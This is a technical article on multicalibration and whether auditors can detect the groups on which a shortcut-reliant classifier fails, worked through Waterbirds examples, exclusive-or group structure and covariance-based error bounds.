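# Can a multicalibration auditor identify the groups on which a shortcut-reliant model fails?

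## What does multicalibration guarantee, and for which groups?

Multicalibration requires a model's predicted probabilities to match observed frequencies across the whole population and within every group that a chosen collection of functions can pick out. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced the idea in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* to protect against unfair predictions. Their motivating example is a lender whose model gives everyone in a poor community the same low probability of repaying a loan, including those who would repay it.

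The same requirement could catch a failure unrelated to fairness. A bird image classifier may rely on a photograph's background because waterbirds mostly appear over water in its training data. The background is then a shortcut feature, which predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it, and the bird is the causal feature, which determines the label. The classifier fails on photographs where the bird and the background point to different labels. These photographs are the shortcut-failure group, and multicalibration helps with them only if something in the chosen collection can distinguish them from the rest.

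### Calibrated on average, wrong on a group

Ordinary calibration is an average over the whole population. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) gives the example of a hospital risk score, where about 30% of the patients who score 0.3 should have the adverse outcome. A score can be calibrated in this sense and still be too high for older patients and too low for the patients of one clinic, as long as the errors cancel.

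A set of 1,000 photographs can illustrate the cancelling. Half show waterbirds (label 1) and half show landbirds (label 0), with 95% of each kind on the matching background. A model that relies entirely on the background outputs a 0.95 probability of "waterbird" for every water scene and 0.05 for every land scene.

| Photographs | Number | Label | Output | Label minus output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
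| Waterbird on water | 475 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Landbird on water | 25 | 0 | 0.95 | −0.95 |
| Landbird on land | 475 | 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Waterbird on land | 25 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Of the 500 photographs with output 0.95, 475 (95%) show waterbirds, and the model's output also matches the actual frequency for the land scenes. The model is therefore perfectly calibrated and 95% accurate, but it is wrong with 95% confidence on all 50 photographs where the bird doesn't match the background.

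Better overall accuracy doesn't reliably reduce bias on particular groups. Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, simulated data with two group attributes and found that random forests often had a lower overall error than a linear model but a larger bias on particular groups.

### Auditors, and two definitions

For an input x with label y, the model outputs p(x), and the residual is y − p(x). An auditor is a function c that assigns each input a number between −1 and 1, and the auditor class C is the set of auditors for which the guarantee holds. The simplest auditor is the indicator of a group, which equals 1 on its members and 0 elsewhere. Values between 0 and 1 express partial membership. The test multiplies the residual by the auditor and averages the product over the audit distribution, which supplies the labelled data. Random errors cancel in this average, leaving the systematic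 ones.

Multiaccuracy is the weaker of the two requirements. It asks that, for every auditor c in C,

|E[(y − p(x)) · c(x)]| ≤ α,

where E denotes the average and α is a tolerance. For the indicator of a group, this limits the model's overall bias on the group. It doesn't separate photographs with high outputs from photographs with low ones. Multicalibration does, by running the test at each output value v and adding up the absolute results:

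Σᵥ |E[(y − v) · c(x) · 1{p(x) = v}]| ≤ α,

where 1{p(x) = v} equals 1 for inputs with output v and 0 for the rest. When outputs vary continuously, narrow confidence bands take the place of exact values. Ye and Li put the same idea differently: the test remains E[(y − p(x)) · c], but the auditor may depend on the output p(x) as well as on x.

The bird example shows how much hangs on the difference. Let c be the indicator of all 50 shortcut-failure photographs. Half of them have residual 0.95 and half −0.95, so the multiaccuracy average is exactly zero and the model passes at any tolerance. Under multicalibration the 25 photographs at output 0.95 contribute 0.02375, the 25 at output 0.05 contribute another 0.02375, and the total of 0.0475 fails any tolerance below that. (Multiaccuracy would also find the problem if the class had a separate auditor for landbirds on water. It is the merged group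 that slips through.)

An auditor that exposes a violation in this way is called a witness, a term from *When does a predictor know its own loss?* by Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025). They also sort tests by the information each one receives. A test that takes only the model's output can check only calibration, while one that also takes the input features can check multicalibration. A third kind also takes a representation, such as the vector that a neural network computes from the input before its final layer.

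The auditor class therefore matters as much as the tolerance. If C contains only functions of the background, every auditor in it assigns the same value to a landbird on water and a waterbird on water, so the shortcut model passes with a multicalibration error of zero.

### Why the promise cannot cover every group

Requiring calibration on all groups, rather than on a chosen class of them, amounts to requiring a perfect model. On the set of all inputs whose true probability is higher than the model's output, the average residual is positive unless the set is empty. On the set whose true probability is lower, the average is negative unless that set is empty. A model with no bias on any subset must leave both sets empty, so its output must equal the true probability everywhere. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues observe that no method can learn such a model from a small sample. *Multiaccuracy* (Kim,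 Ghorbani and Zou, 2018) makes the same point about the class of all statistical tests.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues argue that it is reasonable to demand accuracy only on groups that somebody could have identified in advance. In an example like theirs, a forecaster gives a city an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days, and it rains on eight of them. The two dry days form a "group" on which the forecast was badly off, but nobody could have identified those days beforehand, so it would be odd to expect the forecast to be accurate on them.

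Their compromise is to restrict the guarantee to groups whose membership a function of bounded complexity can compute from the available data. An arbitrary subset of the population could need a description about as long as the population itself. The class of groups might consist of all conjunctions of four attributes, all small decision trees, or, at the extreme, every circuit of polynomial size. The groups may overlap, and nobody has to list them or know that they matter. In a 2024 post on a Columbia University statistics blog, Jessica Hullman describes the result as a middle way between calibration in aggregate and calibration on every pattern of features. Some researchers in medical risk prediction regard the latter as utopian.

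Membership in a group must be computable from the input, without the label. A group whose description mentions wrong predictions needs to be checked carefully against this condition.

### The correction algorithm

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that multicalibrated models exist by giving a procedure that builds one. The procedure can start from a constant output of 1/2 or from an already trained model.

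1. Divide the outputs into bands of width λ.
2. For each group in the class and each band, take the inputs that lie in both, and skip the combination if it is too small to measure.
3. Compare the average output there with the average label.
4. If the gap exceeds the tolerance, shift all the outputs in that combination by the gap, and cut off anything below 0 or above 1.
5. Repeat until no combination shows a violation.

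This process eventually ends, even though groups overlap and a correction for one can introduce error in another. The proof uses the squared error. Suppose a combination has a share w of the population and an average residual δ. Adding δ to the output changes the squared error of a single input from (y − p)² to (y − p − δ)², a drop of 2δ(y − p) − δ². Averaged over the combination, y − p equals δ, so the average drop is 2δ² − δ² = δ². Each correction therefore lowers the population's squared error by w · δ². Cutting outputs off at 0 and 1 can only lower it further.

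In the bird example, the mean squared error starts at 0.0475. Suppose the class contains the shortcut-failure group and the whole population. At output 0.95, the 25 landbirds on water have an average residual of −0.95. The procedure shifts their outputs to 0, which reduces the error by 0.025 × 0.95², or about 0.0226. The same correction for the 25 waterbirds on land reduces the error to about 0.0024. The remaining outputs are now miscalibrated, because the 475 photographs still at 0.95 all show waterbirds and the 475 still at 0.05 all show landbirds. Two more corrections, with the whole population as the group, move those outputs to 1 and 0 and reduce the error to zero.

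Squared error starts at 1 or less and cannot go below zero, so the number of corrections is finite if each one reduces the error by some minimum amount. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that, with estimation noise included and every group holding at least a share γ of the population, each correction reduces squared error by at least α³λγ/16. For α = λ = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, that allows up to 3.2 million corrections, whereas the example needed four. The bound therefore proves that the procedure terminates but is too loose to predict its running time.

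The combinations the procedure checks depend on its current outputs, which depend on earlier answers from the same data. Reusing one sample this way can cause overfitting. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues address this with techniques from differential privacy, which limit how much each answer reveals about individual data points.

### Finding a witness is a learning problem

Most of the work is in step 2, because a useful class may contain far more groups than anyone could check one by one. Instead, an auditor can use a learning algorithm to search for a witness. Kim and colleagues do this by fitting a ridge regression or a decision tree to the residuals. The fitted function is a witness if it correlates with the residuals on fresh data.

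The search requires weak agnostic learning. The learner is agnostic because it does not assume that any function in the class C explains the labels well, and weak because it only has to beat chance by some margin. Whenever some function in C has a correlation with the labels above a threshold ρ, the learner must return a function, not necessarily in C, whose correlation with the labels is above a smaller threshold τ.

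Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that weak agnostic learning and multicalibration are equally hard, up to polynomial factors. To achieve multicalibration with a weak agnostic learner, one runs the learner on the inputs at one output level, using their residuals as labels. If the model is miscalibrated on some group at that level, the group's indicator correlates with the residuals, so the learner must return a function that does too. Shifting the outputs slightly along that function lowers the squared error, and the procedure terminates by the same argument as before. Conversely, anyone who can produce multicalibrated models can do weak agnostic learning, because if a model is multicalibrated for C, the rule "guess 1 if the output is above one half, otherwise 0" correlates with the labels whenever some function in C does.

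Agnostic learning is notoriously hard for rich classes, and the equivalence means that no method of achieving multicalibration can avoid that difficulty in general. The equivalence does not determine how much this difficulty matters for a particular network and class.

Multiaccuracy alone is weaker. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) constructs a perfectly multiaccurate predictor for which some function in the class has a correlation of 1/2 with the labels, but no function of the predictor's outputs has any correlation with them. If a multiaccurate predictor is also calibrated over the whole population, thresholding its outputs does about as well as the best function in the class. That combination is much easier to achieve than multicalibration and may be enough for many purposes, but it is not enough for the bird example. The shortcut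 model is calibrated overall and unbiased on the merged group of 50, so it meets both conditions if that is the only group in the class.

### What the tolerance allows on a small group

So far the question has been whether a group is in the class. Even if it is, the protection may be thin. The definitions above average over the whole population, and for a small group's indicator nearly all the terms in that average are zero. If a group has mass m, its share of the audit distribution, then

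E[(y − p(x)) · c(x)] = m × (average residual on the group).

If the left side is at most α, the average residual on the group can still be as large as α/m. Multicalibration has the same limitation, because α bounds the sum over output levels for the whole population, so the average size of the gap within the group can also reach α/m.

The bird example is a simplified version of Waterbirds, a real dataset that much of the research on shortcuts relies on. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made the dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, they put 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land. A network they trained in the standard way reached 97.3% average test accuracy but 60.0% on its worst group.

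*ExMap* (2024) lists the 4,795 training images as 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) gives the same four sizes but lists the groups in an order that makes the 56 images landbirds on water. Sagawa and colleagues, who built the dataset, identify the smallest group as waterbirds on land.

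With α = 0.01, the model's average output may be off by up to 0.26 for landbirds on water, which make up 3.8% of the images, and by up to 0.86 for waterbirds on land, which make up 1.2%. A model could therefore give these 56 waterbirds an average probability of only 0.14 of being waterbirds and still satisfy the guarantee, even if the class includes exactly this group. At α = 0.012, the guarantee would not constrain the model's average output for them at all.

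Kim and colleagues give a version of this for classification errors. When all members of a group share one label and the class contains the group's indicator and its negative, their bound on the error rate is 2α/m. This is 52% for landbirds on water and 171% for waterbirds on land, so the bound is uninformative for the second group because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

A smaller α would tighten the guarantee but require more data. Keeping the gap for waterbirds on land to 0.1 takes an α of about 0.0012. Okoroafor reports that the number of samples needed to learn a multicalibrated model grows with the cube of 1/α, so an α ten times smaller takes roughly a thousand times the data. Changing the audit distribution can need less data. Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds in their validation and test sets. If waterbirds are 23% of the images in those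 sets, as in training, then waterbirds on land are about 12%, and α = 0.01 keeps their gap below 0.09. This approach requires somebody to know which photographs to collect more of.

Other definitions build the group's size into the tolerance, so interpreting a quoted α requires knowing which definition it follows. Ye and Li's stopping rule divides the violation by the auditor's root-mean-square size, which is √m for the indicator of a group. At α = 0.01, this permits a gap of about 0.05 on landbirds on water and 0.09 on waterbirds on land. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues measure the error relative to the group itself, so α = 0.01 permits a gap of 0.01 on both groups, although their version of multicalibration may ignore a fraction α of each group's members. Their guarantee doesn't cover groups below a minimum share γ, and it requires more data as γ shrinks. Even for multiaccuracy, their sample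 bound scales as 1/(α²γ). With γ low enough to include waterbirds on land, that is roughly 860,000 labelled images before constants and logarithmic factors, about 180 times the size of the Waterbirds training set.

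## Can a shortcut-failure group be written as a function of the input?

These figures all assume that the auditor class contains the shortcut-failure group. It can do so only if the input determines which cases belong to the group, which it does not under the definition most benchmarks use. A small change to the definition solves the problem, provided the auditor has access to the causal feature.

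### Two features that usually agree

Let a(x) be the shortcut feature and c(x) the causal feature. Each equals +1 when it points to label 1 and −1 when it points to label 0. The shortcut-failure group is the set of inputs on which they differ:

S = {x : a(x) ≠ c(x)}.

In the definitions above, c denoted an auditor. From here on, c is the causal feature and g is an auditor. In the bird photographs, a = +1 means a water background and c = +1 means a waterbird, so S consists of landbirds on water and waterbirds on land.

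The photograph example can be simplified to two features, a and c. Each takes the values +1 and −1 equally often, they agree in 95% of cases, and y = 1 exactly when c = +1. The model's representation contains only a, so the best it can do is output 0.95 when a = +1 and 0.05 when a = −1, like the background model above. S makes up 5% of the population.

The nearest existing term for members of S is "bias-conflicting" samples. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) describes each input by a list of attributes, some possibly hidden, and takes one as the label. An input is bias-conflicting if a rule based on a different attribute, correlated with the label, misclassifies it. Other researchers study the same failure under other names, such as simplicity bias or the Clever Hans effect. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*,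 Delzer and Bender (2026) complain that these communities mostly cite only their own work.

Delzer and Bender give each image a second label, 0 or 1, for the shortcut. For features such as background color, they choose arbitrarily which value counts as 1. An arbitrary choice is fine for sorting images into four groups but not for defining S, because flipping the sign of a turns S into its complement. So a = +1 must be the value that accompanies label 1 in the training data.

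### Why an auditor cannot use the benchmark groups

Sagawa and colleagues, whose Waterbirds data the previous section used, form one group for each combination of shortcut and label. Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022) do the same in *Correct-N-Contrast*, as do Delzer and Bender. The group "waterbird on land", for example, has a = −1 and y = 1. The scheme works well for measuring accuracy, since a tester who has the labels can count the errors in each group.

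Including the label in a group's definition causes a problem for calibration. Every member of "waterbird on land" has label 1 by definition, so the label rate in that group is 1 whatever the photographs look like. In "landbird on water" the rate is 0. A model is unbiased on these groups only if it outputs exactly 1 for every member of the first and exactly 0 for every member of the second, but it should output neither value when the input leaves any doubt about the label.

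Suppose annotators flip one label in ten at random, and a model outputs the exact probability of label 1, which is 0.9 for every waterbird and 0.1 for every landbird. Of 2,000 photographs in the usual proportions, 950 show waterbirds on water and 50 show landbirds on water. The group "label 0, water background" then contains 45 of the landbirds and 95 mislabelled waterbirds. The model's average output on this group is 0.64, but the label rate is 0 because every photograph in it has label 0. This looks like a serious violation, even though the model's probabilities are already exact. On the 50 photographs that show a landbird on water, the average output and the expected label rate are both 0.1, so there is no violation.

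Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, make the general point with the simplest label-dependent auditor, g(x, y) = y. At output v, multicalibration requires the average of y(y − v) to be zero. Because y is 0 or 1, this average equals (1 − v) times the share of inputs with label 1. So either v = 1, or no input with output v has label 1. Adding ordinary calibration forces the output to equal the label on every input, which is impossible when labels are noisy. Auditors that depend on x alone never cause this problem. The true probability of the label given x passes all of them, because its average residual is zero at every x. (Wu and colleagues do go on to use label-dependent auditors, for data in which the relation between inputs and labels changes.)

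Groups that depend on the label also pose a practical problem. The correction algorithm shifts the outputs of a group's members, so whoever runs the corrected model has to know which new inputs are members before their labels are available.

### Replacing the label with the causal feature

The definition of S uses c(x) where the benchmarks use y, so S depends only on the input. The two definitions give the same groups when the causal feature fully determines the label and the recorded labels are correct. The first condition holds by definition for Nam and colleagues, whose label is one of the input's attributes. *Mitigating Dataset Bias by Using Per-sample Gradient* (2022) also treats the target attribute and the class as the same, which is safe because it explicitly assumes that the data contain no noisy labels. Kirichenko and colleagues use both definitions in one paper. Their Waterbirds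 groups depend on the label, while their groups for Dominoes, a dataset of two-part images, depend on what the two halves show.

In Waterbirds, the label is supposed to be a function of the bird. *Just Train Twice* (2021) lists the seabirds and waterfowl, from albatross to tern, that count as waterbirds, and every other species is a landbird. The labels break this rule for three species. A species table in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) still lists the Eastern Towhee, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood Pewee as water birds, but the Green-tailed Towhee as a land bird. The errors probably came from a text search for "tern", since all three names contain those letters.

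For these species, the two definitions group photographs differently. A meadowlark pasted onto a forest is in the benchmark's rarest group, "waterbird on land", but it is not in S because the bird and the background agree. A meadowlark pasted onto a lake is in S, but the benchmark groups it with ordinary waterbirds on water, and a model that uses only the background predicts the recorded label correctly.

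The label errors noticeably affect measured results. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that Group DRO, Sagawa and colleagues' method for training a network to do well on its worst group, had a worst-group accuracy of 90.6% with the original labels and 94.1% with corrected ones. With the original labels, it scored higher (91.7%) on a test meant to be harder, in which the only waterbirds on land were seabirds. That restriction happened to exclude the mislabelled species.

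### Three places where the causal feature can be missing

S, written in terms of a and c, is a function of the input only if the input contains both features. If the auditor works on the representation, the representation must contain both as well. The causal feature can be lost at three points.

| Where the causal feature is lost | Example | Can an auditor of the representation express S? | Can an auditor of the raw input express S? |
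|---|---|---|---|
| The input never recorded it | A loan file with the applicant's district but not the income that decides repayment | No | No |
| The input has it, but the representation does not | The two-feature example, with the bird visible in the photograph | No | Yes, if the class can recognize the causal feature |
| The representation has it, but the head gives it little weight | A smile detector that relies on a watermark | Yes, if the class can combine the two features | Yes, if the class can recognize and combine both features |

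If income was never recorded, two applicants with identical files may have different incomes, so one can belong to S and the other not, and no function of the file can separate them. An auditor can use at most the probability that someone belongs to the group. *Learning With Multi-Group Guarantees For Clusterable Subpopulations* (Dai, Haghtalab and Zhao, 2024) studies groups of this kind. It cites audits of résumé screening, which infer demographic identity from names, and methods that estimate it from surname and census tract. One of the paper's two measures counts each person's error toward every group in proportion to their probability of membership, much as auditors allow partial membership.

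The approach of Dai and colleagues does not carry over to S because it assumes that, once the features are known, group membership gives no further information about the label. When a is the only recorded feature, membership in S determines the label once a is known. Among inputs with a = +1, those in S have label 0 and the rest have label 1. In the two-feature example, the probability of membership is also 5% for every input, so an auditor weighted by it is constant and tests only the overall average. A model that outputs 0.95 here is giving the correct probability based on what the file contains.

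A shortcut-failure group can be a function of the input without being a function of the model's representation. In the two-feature example, an auditor of the representation depends only on the background, so it cannot separate a landbird on water from a waterbird on water, however complex it is. An auditor of the photograph can separate them, but only if its function class contains a function that distinguishes landbirds from waterbirds, which is most of the task the network failed to learn.

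Real networks seldom discard a feature so completely. The closest case in the work of Kirichenko and colleagues is a Dominoes dataset, in which each image has a handwritten digit in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. When the digit matched the label in every training image, a logistic regression on the network's representation recovered the vehicle poorly. A more complex function might have recovered it, so this result does not prove that the information was gone. For a real network, "missing from the representation" usually means that auditors in a particular class cannot recover the feature.

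A network can encode the relevant feature but give it too little weight. Delzer and Bender describe a classifier of smiling and unsmiling faces whose images carry a watermark, usually bolder on the smiling ones. For one unsmiling face, a heatmap of the pixels' contributions showed that the network had registered the mouth as evidence for "not smiling", but the bold watermark pulled the decision the other way. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that networks trained on Waterbirds likewise encode the bird but give the background too much weight.

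A model outputs the same 0.95 and 0.05 whether its head gives c a weight of zero or its representation lacks c. Telling these cases apart requires examining the representation.

### The group is an exclusive-or

Even with both features in the representation, S is an awkward group to express. A photograph belongs to it when exactly one of "water background" and "waterbird" is true, which makes S an exclusive-or. In terms of a and c,

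1[a ≠ c] = (1 − ac)/2,

because the product ac is 1 when the features agree and −1 when they differ.

Suppose a and c are each linear functions of the representation. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) finds good evidence that networks store some features linearly, but also clear counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which language models arrange in a circle. If the assumption holds for a and c, a linear auditor can compute any function of the form w₀ + w₁a + w₂c. Its values at the two points in S, (+1, −1) and (−1, +1), add up to 2w₀, and so do its values at the two points outside S. The indicator of S needs these sums to be 2 and 0, so no choice of weights produces it.

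In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) tested the complement of this group, 1[a = b], for two ±1 features embedded at random in a 64-dimensional space. A linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the representation, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.501, which is chance. A quadratic probe, which can multiply coordinates, reached 1.000. An affine change of coordinates does not help the linear probe, because a linear function remains linear, up to a constant, after the change.

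Lee and Kondor also give an example from chatbot monitoring, where the target is a mismatch between the risk of a request and the response, meaning that the model either complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. A linear classifier scored 0.906 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.974 for a full quadratic classifier. So a linear method can do much better than chance on an exclusive-or target. How well it does depends on how the data are spread over the four combinations of the two variables.

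Two facts reduce this difficulty. First, each half of S can be expressed with a threshold, since a − c exceeds 1 only for landbirds on water and c − a exceeds 1 only for waterbirds on land. Second, multicalibration tests each confidence band separately, and S can be simpler to express within a band. In the two-feature example, every input with output 0.95 has a = +1, so within that band S is the set of landbirds, and its indicator is the linear function (1 − c)/2.

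Some networks may compute the product themselves. The experiments discussed in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* found linear directions in a language model for the exclusive-or of apparently unrelated features. This may not hold for other models. One commenter who tried to reproduce the result on another model could read off each feature with more than 90% accuracy, but their exclusive-or with at most 75%. The rule "either feature is present" also achieves 75% when all four combinations are equally common. In a toy network, *Compressed Computation* (2025) found that reading off an exclusive-or took much larger weights than reading off a single feature (up to about 13, compared with 4). The usual penalties on large weights would therefore make a probe less likely to learn the exclusive-or.

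### Expressing the group and having a witness

An auditor doesn't have to express S to expose the model's failure on it. It only has to correlate with the residuals, and in the two-feature example these have a simpler form than S does. The label is (1 + c)/2 and the output is (1 + 0.9a)/2, so the residual is

y − p = (c − 0.9a)/2.

This is linear in a and c. The auditor can be c itself. The average of ac is 0.9, so the average of the residual times c is (1 − 0.81)/2 = 0.095, which makes c a witness even for multiaccuracy. The indicator of S picks out exactly the right inputs but is not a witness for multiaccuracy, as the merged group of 50 photographs showed.

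A witness of this kind does not identify the group, because correcting the model along c raises the output for every waterbird and lowers it for every landbird, including the 95% of inputs on which the shortcut worked. Corrections along a and c together can still bring the output to (1 + c)/2, which is the label, without the auditor separating the members of S from the rest. All of this requires the auditor to have access to c, which the representation in the two-feature example does not provide.

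## What does the guarantee say about a group the representation cannot express?

If the auditors see only the representation φ(x), multicalibration can at most bring a model to the best prediction available from φ(x), which is p = E[y | φ], the average label among all inputs that share a representation. The average residual of p is zero at every value of φ, so p passes every test that an auditor of φ could run, even with a tolerance of zero. It can still be badly wrong on a group S that the representation cannot express.

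### The error is a covariance

Let 1_S equal 1 for members of S and 0 for other inputs. Among inputs that share a representation, the average of the residual times this indicator is

E[(y − p) · 1_S | φ] = E[y · 1_S | φ] − E[y | φ] · E[1_S | φ] = Cov(y, 1_S | φ).

The first equality holds because p is the same number for all of these inputs, and the second is the definition of covariance. Dividing the covariance by the share of these inputs that belong to S gives the average residual on S. So the best model errs on S to the extent that the average label of S differs from that of the other inputs it cannot distinguish from S.

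*Omnipredictors* (2021) defines multicalibration by requiring every auditor in the class to have a small covariance with the label within each cell of a partition of the inputs. This requirement does not apply to the indicator of S if the indicator is outside the class.

The covariance is zero, and S is safe, under any of these conditions:

- The representation determines who belongs to S. Then 1_S does not vary among inputs with the same φ, so it cannot covary with anything.
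- The representation determines the label probability, meaning that E[y | φ] = E[y | x]. The labels may still be noisy, but S is a function of x, and the noise that remains once x is known has no correlation with it.
- Membership and label both vary among inputs with the same φ, but without any correlation.

*The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018) gives an early related result. It bounds a similar gap between groups by the mutual information between label and group given the features, which is zero when label and group are independent given the features.

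The first condition depends only on the representation and the group, while the other two also depend on the labels. *Communication Complexity of Universal Features* (2026) shows that, up to a factor of two in the error, the representations that keep the best prediction multicalibrated under every possible labelling are those that approximately preserve every group in the class. A representation that hides a group can therefore still allow multicalibrated predictions on one task but not on another.

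### Why a missing causal feature is the bad case

In the two-feature example, φ is a. Among inputs with a = +1, members of S have label 0 and all others have label 1, so y = 1 − 1_S. The covariance of y and 1_S is then minus the variance of 1_S, which is −0.05 × 0.95 = −0.0475. Dividing by 0.05 gives an average residual on S of −0.95, which matches the model's output of 0.95 when every label in S is 0. For a = −1 the signs reverse, so the model outputs 0.05 and every label in S is 1. The model is perfectly multicalibrated for every function of a, but its probabilities on S are off by 0.95.

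The gap is this large because, once a is known, the causal feature determines both membership in S and the label. The representation may be equally unable to express the group of photographs taken before noon, but if morning and afternoon photographs over water show the same mix of birds, the covariance is zero and the group is not harmed.

A more reliable shortcut makes the gap wider and harder to notice. If a share q of the inputs with a = +1 belong to S, the model outputs 1 − q for all of them, which is also its error on S. But S contributes only q(1 − q) to the average error. Lowering q from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the gap from 0.95 to 0.99 and cuts the contribution from 0.0475 to 0.0099. Noisy labels shrink the gap but don't remove it. If q = 0.05 and annotators flip one label in ten, the model outputs 0.86 when a = +1, the label rate in S is 0.1, and the gap is 0.76.

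Outputs like the 0.95 also arise in practice. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, argue that ordinary training calibrates a disease classifier to the disease's prevalence among patients with the shortcut and its prevalence among patients without it. The classifier is then overconfident in one group and underconfident in the other.

More data on a and y would not reveal the problem. In a hypothetical second world, the photograph holds no further clue to the label, and each input with a = +1 has a 95% chance of label 1. The true probability for these inputs is then 0.95, and the exceptions are due to chance. Both worlds produce the same joint distribution of a and y, so no test that uses only these two variables can distinguish them.

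Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, split a model's expected loss into calibration loss, grouping loss and irreducible loss. Grouping loss is how much the true probabilities vary among inputs that receive the same score. The mean squared error is 0.0475 in both worlds, but it is all grouping loss in the shortcut world and all irreducible loss in the random world. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) describes the grouping term as the information lost in compressing the input to a score, and notes that this loss determines what recalibration can fix.

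### Other predictions from the same representation

The best prediction minimizes squared error, but another function of a might do better on S. A model that outputs 0 when a = +1 and 1 when a = −1 is right on all of S and wrong on the other 95% of inputs. A model that outputs 0.5 for every input is multicalibrated for a class containing only the whole population and S, because half of each has label 1. However, this model ignores the shortcut and is no more accurate than a coin toss.

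Even that option is unavailable if the class lists landbirds on water and waterbirds on land separately. The only outputs calibrated on both groups are 0 for a = +1 and 1 for a = −1, and those are miscalibrated on the population as a whole. *A Unifying Perspective on Multi-Calibration* (2023) covers the general case, in which group membership comes separately from the features the predictor uses. Different groups may then need different predictions for the same features, and a fully multicalibrated predictor may not exist.

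### A bound made of two products

The identity above assumes that the model already makes the best prediction from φ. For any other p that depends only on φ, a second term appears:

E[(y − p) · 1_S | φ] = Cov(y, 1_S | φ) + (E[y | φ] − p) · P(S | φ).

The second term comes from error that is visible in the representation, and auditors of φ can remove it. They cannot touch the first.

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) turns this split into a theorem that allows for a limited auditor class and a nonzero tolerance. The paper's subject is language models that judge which of two answers a person would prefer, and its groups are comparisons in which, for instance, one answer is longer. The theorem applies to any group that is a function of the raw input. For a confidence band I, it bounds the average gap on the part of S inside the band:

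gap ≤ (ατ + P(I) · [λμ + ψχ]) / P(S and I).

Here μ is the paper's second quantity. The table gives numbers for the shortcut model in the band at 0.95, with α = 0 and an auditor g that equals 0.05 everywhere.

| Term | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| λ, uncaptured error | Root-mean-square part of the model's true error, E[y \| x] − p, that φ cannot predict | 0.218 |
| μ, uncaptured membership | Root-mean-square part of 1_S that φ cannot predict | 0.218 |
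| ψ, group-approximation error | Root-mean-square distance between P(S \| φ) and the auditor g | 0 |
| χ, visible error | Limit on the error that φ can predict | 0 |
| ατ, calibration slack | Violation that the tolerance still permits along g | 0 |

The scale τ is the square root of E[g² · p(1 − p)], so the permitted violation grows with the variance of the labels, weighted by g². The visible error χ has two parts. The first is the distance between the error that φ can predict and a weighted sum of auditors. The second is √(Cα / P(I)), where C caps the total size of the weights. If the auditors can approximate the visible error, multicalibration makes it small.

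The proof starts by replacing 1_S with the auditor g plus a remainder. Multicalibration limits the violation along g to ατ. The remainder and the model's error are then each split into a part that φ predicts and a part that it does not. The mixed products average to zero, which leaves one product of unpredicted parts and one of predicted parts. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the root-mean-squares, so the averages of these two products are at most λμ and ψχ, respectively.

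In the example, the model's true error in this band is 0.05 for 95% of the inputs and −0.95 for the other 5%, so λ² = 0.0475. Membership has the same variance, so μ² = 0.0475 too. The band holds half the population, and its part of S holds 0.025. The bound is

0.5 × 0.0475 / 0.025 = 0.95,

exactly the true gap. Cauchy–Schwarz loses nothing here because the two unpredicted parts are mirror images: wherever one equals 0.05, the other equals −0.05, and wherever one equals −0.95, the other equals 0.95.

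Tightening the tolerance would hardly change this. With α = 0.01, the slack adds less than half a percentage point to the bound.

λ is hard to measure because it depends on E[y | x], which is unknown. Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate grouping loss by dividing the inputs into regions and comparing average labels across regions at the same score. This gives only a lower bound, because it misses variation within each region. If the regions depend only on a, the estimate for the shortcut model is zero.

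An upper limit on the gap is easier to obtain. λ² cannot exceed the mean squared error (MSE) in the band, and if a share q of the band belongs to the group, μ² cannot exceed q(1 − q). With no visible error and no slack, the gap is therefore at most √(MSE · (1 − q)/q), which is again 0.95 in the example. To guarantee a gap below 0.1 on an unseen group with q = 0.05, the MSE would have to be about 0.0005, roughly 1/90 of the shortcut model's.

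### What naming the group is worth

A better proof could not remove the product λμ from the bound. Proposition 1 in *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* constructs cases in which the model is perfectly calibrated, the bound's other terms are all zero, and the gap equals the bound. The input records only whether someone belongs to the group, the representation is a constant, and the model outputs 0.5 for everyone. If the group is 5% of the population, all its members can have label 1 while 47.4% of the others do, which keeps the overall rate at one half. The gap on the group is then 0.5, the largest this construction allows. The two-feature example shows that a confident model can fail in the same way, with a gap near 1.

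The proposition is an existence result. It rules out a general guarantee without the product, but a particular network may have a much smaller gap than its bound.

Corollary 1's remedy is to append the group's indicator to the representation and include that coordinate in the auditor class. The representation then determines membership, so μ = 0, and the auditor matches the group exactly, so ψ = 0. The only remaining term is ατ / P(S and I). The shortcut model clearly fails this test. Its violation in each band is 0.02375, and τ for the indicator of S is about 0.049, so the model would pass only if α were above roughly 0.49.

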